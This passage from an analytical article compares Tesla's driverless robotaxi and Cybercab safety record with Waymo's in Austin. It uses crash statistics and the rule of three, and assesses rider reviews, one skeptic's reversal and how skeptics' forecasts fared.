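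The 100 percent figure for Austin means Waymo had no such crashes there, but serious crashes are rare and Waymo had driven far fewer miles in Austin than in its older markets. The results for all areas are much less likely to be due to luck.

In an older version of Waymo's analysis, most of the improvement over human drivers came from having fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (10, compared with 262 expected of human drivers) and with pedestrians (5, compared with 66). The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes (57, compared with 102), which makes sense because a robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

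Waymo has an interest in the results when it analyzes its own cars, but it publishes its crashes and mileage for other researchers to check. It also reports how many of its collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which helps separate trivial contacts from real crashes.

### The rule of three

A clean record over a short distance can be luck. Statisticians allow for this with a quick estimate called the rule of three. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a certain kind of event, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per mile.

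The rule follows from the chance of having no events in *n* miles, which is e^(−*rn*) if events happen independently at an average rate of *r* per mile. This chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so *r* is about 3/*n*. A higher rate would make a record of no events even less likely, so we can treat 3/*n* as the upper limit.

In other words, zero observed events are compatible with a true average of up to three over the same distance. For Tesla, this gives:

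| Event | Distance | Tesla's count | Upper limit | Expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 3.1 million miles | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Airbag crashes | 3.1 million miles | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Deaths | 10 million miles | 0 | 3 | About 0.13 |

The injury result is quite strong, because counting the one hospitalization in the federal data raises the upper limit only to 4.7, well below nine. The margin for airbag crashes is much narrower. If humans would have had only three such crashes on the same streets at the same hours, Tesla's record would no longer show an advantage at this level of confidence.

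Tesla's driverless cars have driven too few miles to show much about their death rate. The United States had 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023. At that rate, average human drivers would have an 88 percent chance of driving 10 million miles without a death.

Tesla would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. This figure uses the 2023 national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles (3 divided by 1.26 per 100 million is 238 million). The rate fell to about 1.2 in 2024, which raises the requirement to 250 million miles. At its early December pace of 1.6 million miles a week, Tesla would need almost three more years. A single death would raise the requirement to roughly 380 million miles at the 2023 rate.

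The national rate also includes highways and rural roads, where crashes are often deadlier. If fewer people die per mile on the city streets Tesla uses, its cars would need to drive even more miles to show that they match human drivers there.

Waymo has driven more than 240 million miles, but the rule of three can't be used to estimate its death rate because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Waymo's combined figure for serious and fatal injuries is more useful because it provides more crashes to compare.

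### Which claims hold up?

In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis were four to eight times worse than human drivers, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. The lower multiple used Tesla's own figure for how often humans crash, and the higher one used police reports. Tesla's redactions made the crashes hard to judge at the time. The descriptions it released in May show that many were trivial or caused by someone else, so they don't support the claim that the cars were four to eight times as dangerous as human drivers.

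The crashes were still a bad sign, since a monitor was aboard to prevent them. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) argued that Tesla should have to match taxi drivers, not average drivers. It cited a New York study in which taxi and livery drivers had crash rates one-third lower than other drivers. That is a reasonable standard for a taxi service, although New York's drivers may not be typical. But lowering the expected number of injury crashes by a third, from nine to six, would still leave Tesla's record looking good.

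Tesla's safety claims are better supported now than they were in the summer. In July Ashok Elluswamy told investors that the service had "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 driverless miles, as Compton reported. By Tesla's later benchmark, human drivers would average about one injury crash over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of none. The October report covers eight times as many miles, so its low injury count is much harder to explain by luck.

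Tesla's executives have also said that FSD in customers' cars is ten times safer than a human driver. The robotaxi figures don't show that the taxis are that safe. The upper limit is three injury crashes against nine expected, which shows only that the taxis have at most a third as many as expected.

The claim about customers' cars has other problems. Markey and Blumenthal wrote that Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with a broader category in federal data, crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. It had also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer modern safety features. Customers' cars also drive on a different mix of roads from the taxis. Only 42 percent of the miles in Tesla's October report on FSD were off the highway, according to Motorhead.

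Elluswamy also told investors that the service proved cameras alone were enough for safe driving. The injury record is evidence against Waymo's warning that a system built up from driver assistance can't safely run without a driver. But it can't show that lidar and radar would add nothing, and those sensors might well help cars that have hit poles, chains and posts.

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote in January that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver, Fortune reported. The evidence on injury crashes now favors both companies over human drivers, and it is much stronger for Waymo. But it doesn't show which company is safer, because Tesla's true injury rate could be a third of the human rate or far lower, and Waymo's estimate of 82 percent fewer injury crashes falls within that range.

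## What did people who rode in Cybercabs and Waymos conclude?

Tesla's cars impressed many of the people who rode in them, and one longtime skeptic changed his mind after driving thousands of miles in his own Tesla. Other skeptics did not change their minds, some because they had objections that a ride could not settle. The closest comparisons with Waymo date from 2025, when Tesla's taxis were Model Ys with an employee aboard.

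### Rides in Austin

Lowe (2026) flew to Austin to try the Cybercab for the technology magazine T3 and came away thinking that Tesla could drive Waymo, its bigger rival, out of business. The review, *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered*, published on 10 November, also said the car raised questions for Uber. Jeremy Clarkson had a much worse time that season. One Cybercab got stuck, and he said another ran red lights. Both accounts could easily be accurate, since a service that usually works will still fail some passengers.

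In August 2025, reviewer Marques Brownlee booked a Tesla and a Waymo back to back in Austin. He found very little difference between them, according to Renesis (2025) in *Marques Brownlee books back-to-back Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo rides in Texas*. That fall, Motor Trend took seven rides in Tesla's Model Ys and compared them with Waymo's Jaguars in *SMOOTH BUT GLITCHY* (2025). Many of the rides people have described since could also be called smooth but glitchy.

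Timothy B. Lee watched videos of other people's rides for *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis*, published in his AI newsletter, Understanding AI. He found that the cars struggled with pulling over. The app had a button for getting out early, and it worked badly at least twice. One car let its passengers out in the middle of an intersection, then stayed there for another 30 seconds, blocking cross traffic. Another tried to drop a passenger off in a left-turn lane, and the passenger had to call support to continue the ride.

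Lee watched far less Waymo video than Tesla video but still saw a case of "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for something that isn't there. He concluded that this might be as much of a problem for Waymo as for Tesla. His caution makes sense, because watching more video of one company's cars will reveal more of their mistakes.

Both companies' cars also made mistakes this fall. In September a Cybercab got stuck in a hotel parking lot and ended the ride, leaving its passenger where he had started (Landymore, 2026, *Bumbling Cybercab Gets Trapped in Hotel Parking Lot*). In November a Waymo in Austin turned right into the wrong lane and trapped a Cybercab between itself and a second Waymo. The Cybercab's screen still read "Arriving soon" (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*).

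People who ride in robotaxis regularly tend to like them. A Sherwood News reporter rode them around the San Francisco Bay Area for a couple of weeks and found that everyone who had used one saw it as the future. But people who dislike the idea mostly stay out of the cars, so interviews with passengers rarely include them. The Bay Area Teslas also had human drivers, so their passengers' opinions are weak evidence about Tesla's driverless service.

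### Why the Cybercab is not Level 5

Lowe mistakenly called the Cybercab the first Level 5 vehicle open to the public because it has no steering wheel. The levels depend on where and when a car can drive itself, not on whether it has controls for a human driver. The Cybercab is a Level 4 car because it carries passengers only inside a mapped service area.

Lacking a steering wheel doesn't make a car Level 5, because Waymo could remove the steering wheels from its cars without improving how they drive. The Cybercab also wasn't the first robotaxi without manual controls, because Zoox was already carrying passengers in one.

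The mistake matters for Lowe's forecast about Waymo. If Tesla had a Level 5 car, it could open in a new city as soon as it had permission and enough vehicles, and Waymo's years of mapping and local testing would be worth much less. With a Level 4 car, Tesla still has to check each new city before opening there.

### A skeptic who changed his mind

AGI Friday is a weekly AI newsletter whose author has followed Tesla's self-driving claims closely. He has friends at Waymo, went to graduate school with one of its chief executives and strongly dislikes Musk. He now owns a Tesla but has peeled off the front logo and put a sticker on the back that says he would rather be in a Waymo.

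In spring 2025 he predicted in AGI Friday's *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis* that Tesla would miss its summer launch. The service opened in June with an employee in every car. A month later he still thought it slightly more likely than not that Tesla was staging controlled demonstrations while it finished the technology. In November he added another possibility, that Tesla was keeping its mileage low enough to rely on luck.

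The day after Tesla's first rides without a monitor in January 2026, he published AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?*. He knew of only five cases in which an empty car had picked up a customer. He thought all of these explanations were at least plausible:

- Tesla had solved the problem and was being very cautious.
- Tesla was getting there gradually, and its milestones were real.
- Tesla wasn't close. Its cars would crash about every 13,000 miles without supervision, and the milestones were rigged demonstrations.

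He leaned toward doubt, partly because Tesla had not applied for permits in places that would require it to disclose as much as Waymo does. He had never thought camera-only driving was impossible, since people drive by sight, but he expected it to take longer. He wrote that he would be "officially super wrong" if Tesla achieved Level 4 with cameras alone by summer 2026.

He also said he would change his mind if, for example, the YouTuber Dirty Tesla, a Tesla fan he trusted, felt comfortable reading a book in the driver's seat, or if owners could drive 100,000 miles between safety-critical interventions, up from at most 13,000.

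He reversed himself in May, in AGI Friday's *Teslapologetics* (2026), because of four kinds of evidence. He now considered Tesla's software at least as good as human drivers but worse than Waymo, and put it somewhere between Level 3 and Level 4. (At Level 3, a person can stop watching the road but has to take over when the car asks.)

First, his own car had driven him thousands of miles, and he had never had to intervene for safety. Second, Tesla had just released descriptions of its 17 robotaxi crashes in Austin, and he blamed the Tesla for only five or six of them. In February, when he knew of nine crashes but had no details, he had guessed that the Tesla was at fault in 3.45 of them.

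The third was Tesla's letter to Senator Markey. He had been unsure whether Tesla was using hidden human drivers to make its cars look better, because a remote operator had been driving in two of the 17 crashes. He concluded from the letter that it was not, because Tesla described tight limits on remote driving and he assumed it would not lie to a senator.

His fourth argument was that Tesla fans constantly film their cars and have every incentive to post shocking failures, yet he was almost sure they had recorded no injury caused by the recent software in many millions of miles. This argument is reasonable for failures that people film, but not every owner who crashes will upload the video. Tesla's redactions also hide details that might show whether the software was at fault in the fatal New Jersey crash.

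His verdict applied only to a car with Tesla's current hardware and version 14 or later of FSD, in its gentlest setting, called Sloth. He found that no other setting obeyed speed limits. He recommended using the system in daylight and good weather, and looking up whenever the car slowed, accelerated or turned. The car could still make mistakes, such as stopping in an intersection and needing a nudge to continue.

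### How strong was his evidence?

Five or six crashes in roughly 2 million miles is one every 330,000 to 400,000 miles. That is within his range for human drivers, one at-fault crash every 100,000 to 500,000 miles, while Waymo's cars went millions of miles between at-fault crashes. But with only five crashes, chance could greatly affect Tesla's rate. If the crashes happened independently, the true rate could be anywhere from about one every 170,000 miles to one every 1.2 million.

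The cars in those 17 crashes also had monitors aboard, who may have prevented other crashes. The record therefore measures the software and the monitors together, but his conclusion was about the software alone. He did not report that either of his January tests had been met, though his own driving was a small version of the second.

He treats his car as safe enough to take his eyes off the road, although the law requires him to watch it while using FSD. This is risky by his own reasoning, since he has argued for months that even a lifetime of driving is too little data. Still, his reversal deserves more weight than praise from a fan, because he had publicly committed to the opposite view and explained his evidence in enough detail for readers to disagree with it.

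### How the skeptics' forecasts turned out

He gave his verdict in May, before his summer deadline, and had already conceded much of the point. On 20 August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running fully autonomously. The Cybercab followed two weeks later. His January forecast was wrong in the ordinary sense of Level 4.

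The public forecasting question *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* sets a stricter test. Its rules allow a service to be limited to one neighborhood and kept off highways, but passengers must be able to choose any destination within the area, and a car with a backup driver is presumed to need one. The June 2025 launch does badly under these rules because each car had an employee in it. The Cybercab service meets all of these conditions, except perhaps on trips that end in a hotel parking lot.

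Tesla announced several expansions in its first two and a half months of service, but in September 2025 Lee argued in Understanding AI's *Tesla is (still) following in Waymo’s footsteps* that building a robotaxi service takes years, not months.

| Source and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Friday, spring 2025 | No Tesla robotaxis that summer | The service opened in June with an employee in every car |
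| AGI Friday, June 2025 | No ordinary customer would have a car deliver itself that summer | Correct, and there was still no second delivery by January |
| Understanding AI, September 2025 | Growth would take years, not months | Austin still had about 40 cars in March 2026, but Tesla had 1,507 registered in Texas by mid-November |
| AGI Friday, January 2026 | No camera-only Level 4 by summer 2026 | Tesla was running driverless cars in Austin by then |
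| AGI Friday, January 2026 | People would be able to read in the driver's seat of a Tesla by 2031 | He considered it safe in his own car by May 2026, with conditions |

The skeptics were too pessimistic about whether the technology would work, but often right about how long Tesla would take to use it widely. The doubts in January were also reasonable at the time. More than a month after that post, outside trackers had identified only eight driverless Teslas in Austin.

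In January he also predicted at least one death by the end of August if Tesla owners drove 100 million miles without properly supervising FSD. This forecast is almost impossible to score because nobody outside Tesla can count those miles.

### The skeptics who did not move

People who argue about the Cybercab often conflate the claims that the cars are driverless, that they are safe enough, and that Tesla will beat Waymo. The remaining skeptics mostly object to one of these claims, and good evidence for one may not support the others.

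**Are the cars driverless?** Ecarma doubted at launch that the cars should be called autonomous, because they still seemed to rely on remote operators. People do still rescue the cars, but a Level 4 car is allowed to get help once it has stopped, and Waymo's cars get help too. Tesla's operators can't steer a Cybercab through moving traffic, so the software has to do that itself. Of the three claims, the claim that the cars are driverless has the strongest evidence.

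**Are they safe enough?** Manton Reece, a blogger who began seeing Cybercabs in Texas shortly before the launch, does not plan to ride in one. Reece (2026) could not understand why Tesla stubbornly ignored lidar. He said the Cybercab's cameras might be better than those in other Teslas, and guessed that it drove a little better than the average person, "but not *much* better." Tesla's injury record since then suggests a larger advantage. Someone who accepts that record could still want lidar if it would prevent some of the remaining crashes.

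TechRadar was unconvinced by the first Model Y rides in June 2025, when it published *I'm not buying the Tesla robotaxi hype*, and at the Cybercab launch it still doubted that Tesla would catch up with Waymo. In October, Lambert gave the national mileage gap as his main reason for doubting it. That gap has since narrowed from about sevenfold to threefold, which weakens his argument, but Waymo is still well ahead.

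DSHR's Blog argued that a taxi with a paid driver and room for only one passenger would never make economic sense. Its author had seen three Cybercabs by February, each with a person driving it from one of the two seats. Tesla has since removed the driver, which answers this objection, but it hasn't shown that the service makes money.

Some people object to Tesla because of Musk, regardless of how well the car drives. After the May reversal, some AGI Friday readers said that giving Musk any help was morally unacceptable, while others asked why AGI Friday was discussing politics at all. Someone can reasonably refuse to give Musk money, but that is a separate question from whether the car is safe.

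### How much can a ride show?

A ride is a good way to judge comfort and to see whether the car hesitates at turns, takes a sensible route and stops where the passenger wants to get out. Several rides can give a rough idea of the wait. If waits typically vary by about 10 minutes either way, the average over 20 rides will usually be within 5 minutes of the true average. The tester has to book at different times of day, as Reuters did in April, and count the times when no car was available.

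Rides are much worse for measuring how often failures happen. Suppose a reviewer takes 20 rides and nothing goes wrong. If each ride has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of 20 good rides is (1 − *p*)^20. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.14, so 20 good rides show only, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than about one ride in seven fails.

| True failure rate | Chance that 20 rides all go well |
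|---|---|
| 1 ride in 5 | 1% |
| 1 ride in 7 | 5% |
| 1 ride in 20 | 36% |
| 1 ride in 100 | 82% |

A service that failed on one ride in 20 would annoy its regular customers, but more than a third of reviewers who took 20 rides would see no problem. Motor Trend's test included only seven rides, and seven rides without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in three.

Comparing two companies takes even more rides. A tester would need about 280 rides with each to have a good chance of telling a service that fails on one ride in 20 from one that fails on one in 100. The rides should be between the same places at similar times, so that both services face similar traffic. The tester would also have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, because a fan may excuse a strange detour or hard brake that a critic would count.

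Even a 20-ride test would show almost nothing about serious crashes. Waymo's rides in California average 4.25 miles, so 20 rides would cover about 85 miles. Tesla's benchmark for human drivers is one injury crash every 345,000 miles. A robotaxi that had injury crashes ten times as often would still have a 99.8 percent chance of finishing all 20 rides without one.

Someone who rode 13,000 miles a year for 50 years without an injury crash would still not have shown that the car was as safe as Tesla's benchmark for human drivers. After those 650,000 miles, the car's true rate could still be as high as one injury crash every 217,000 miles, which is worse than the benchmark. To show with 95 percent confidence that the car was at least as safe, they would need to ride for about 80 years without an injury crash.
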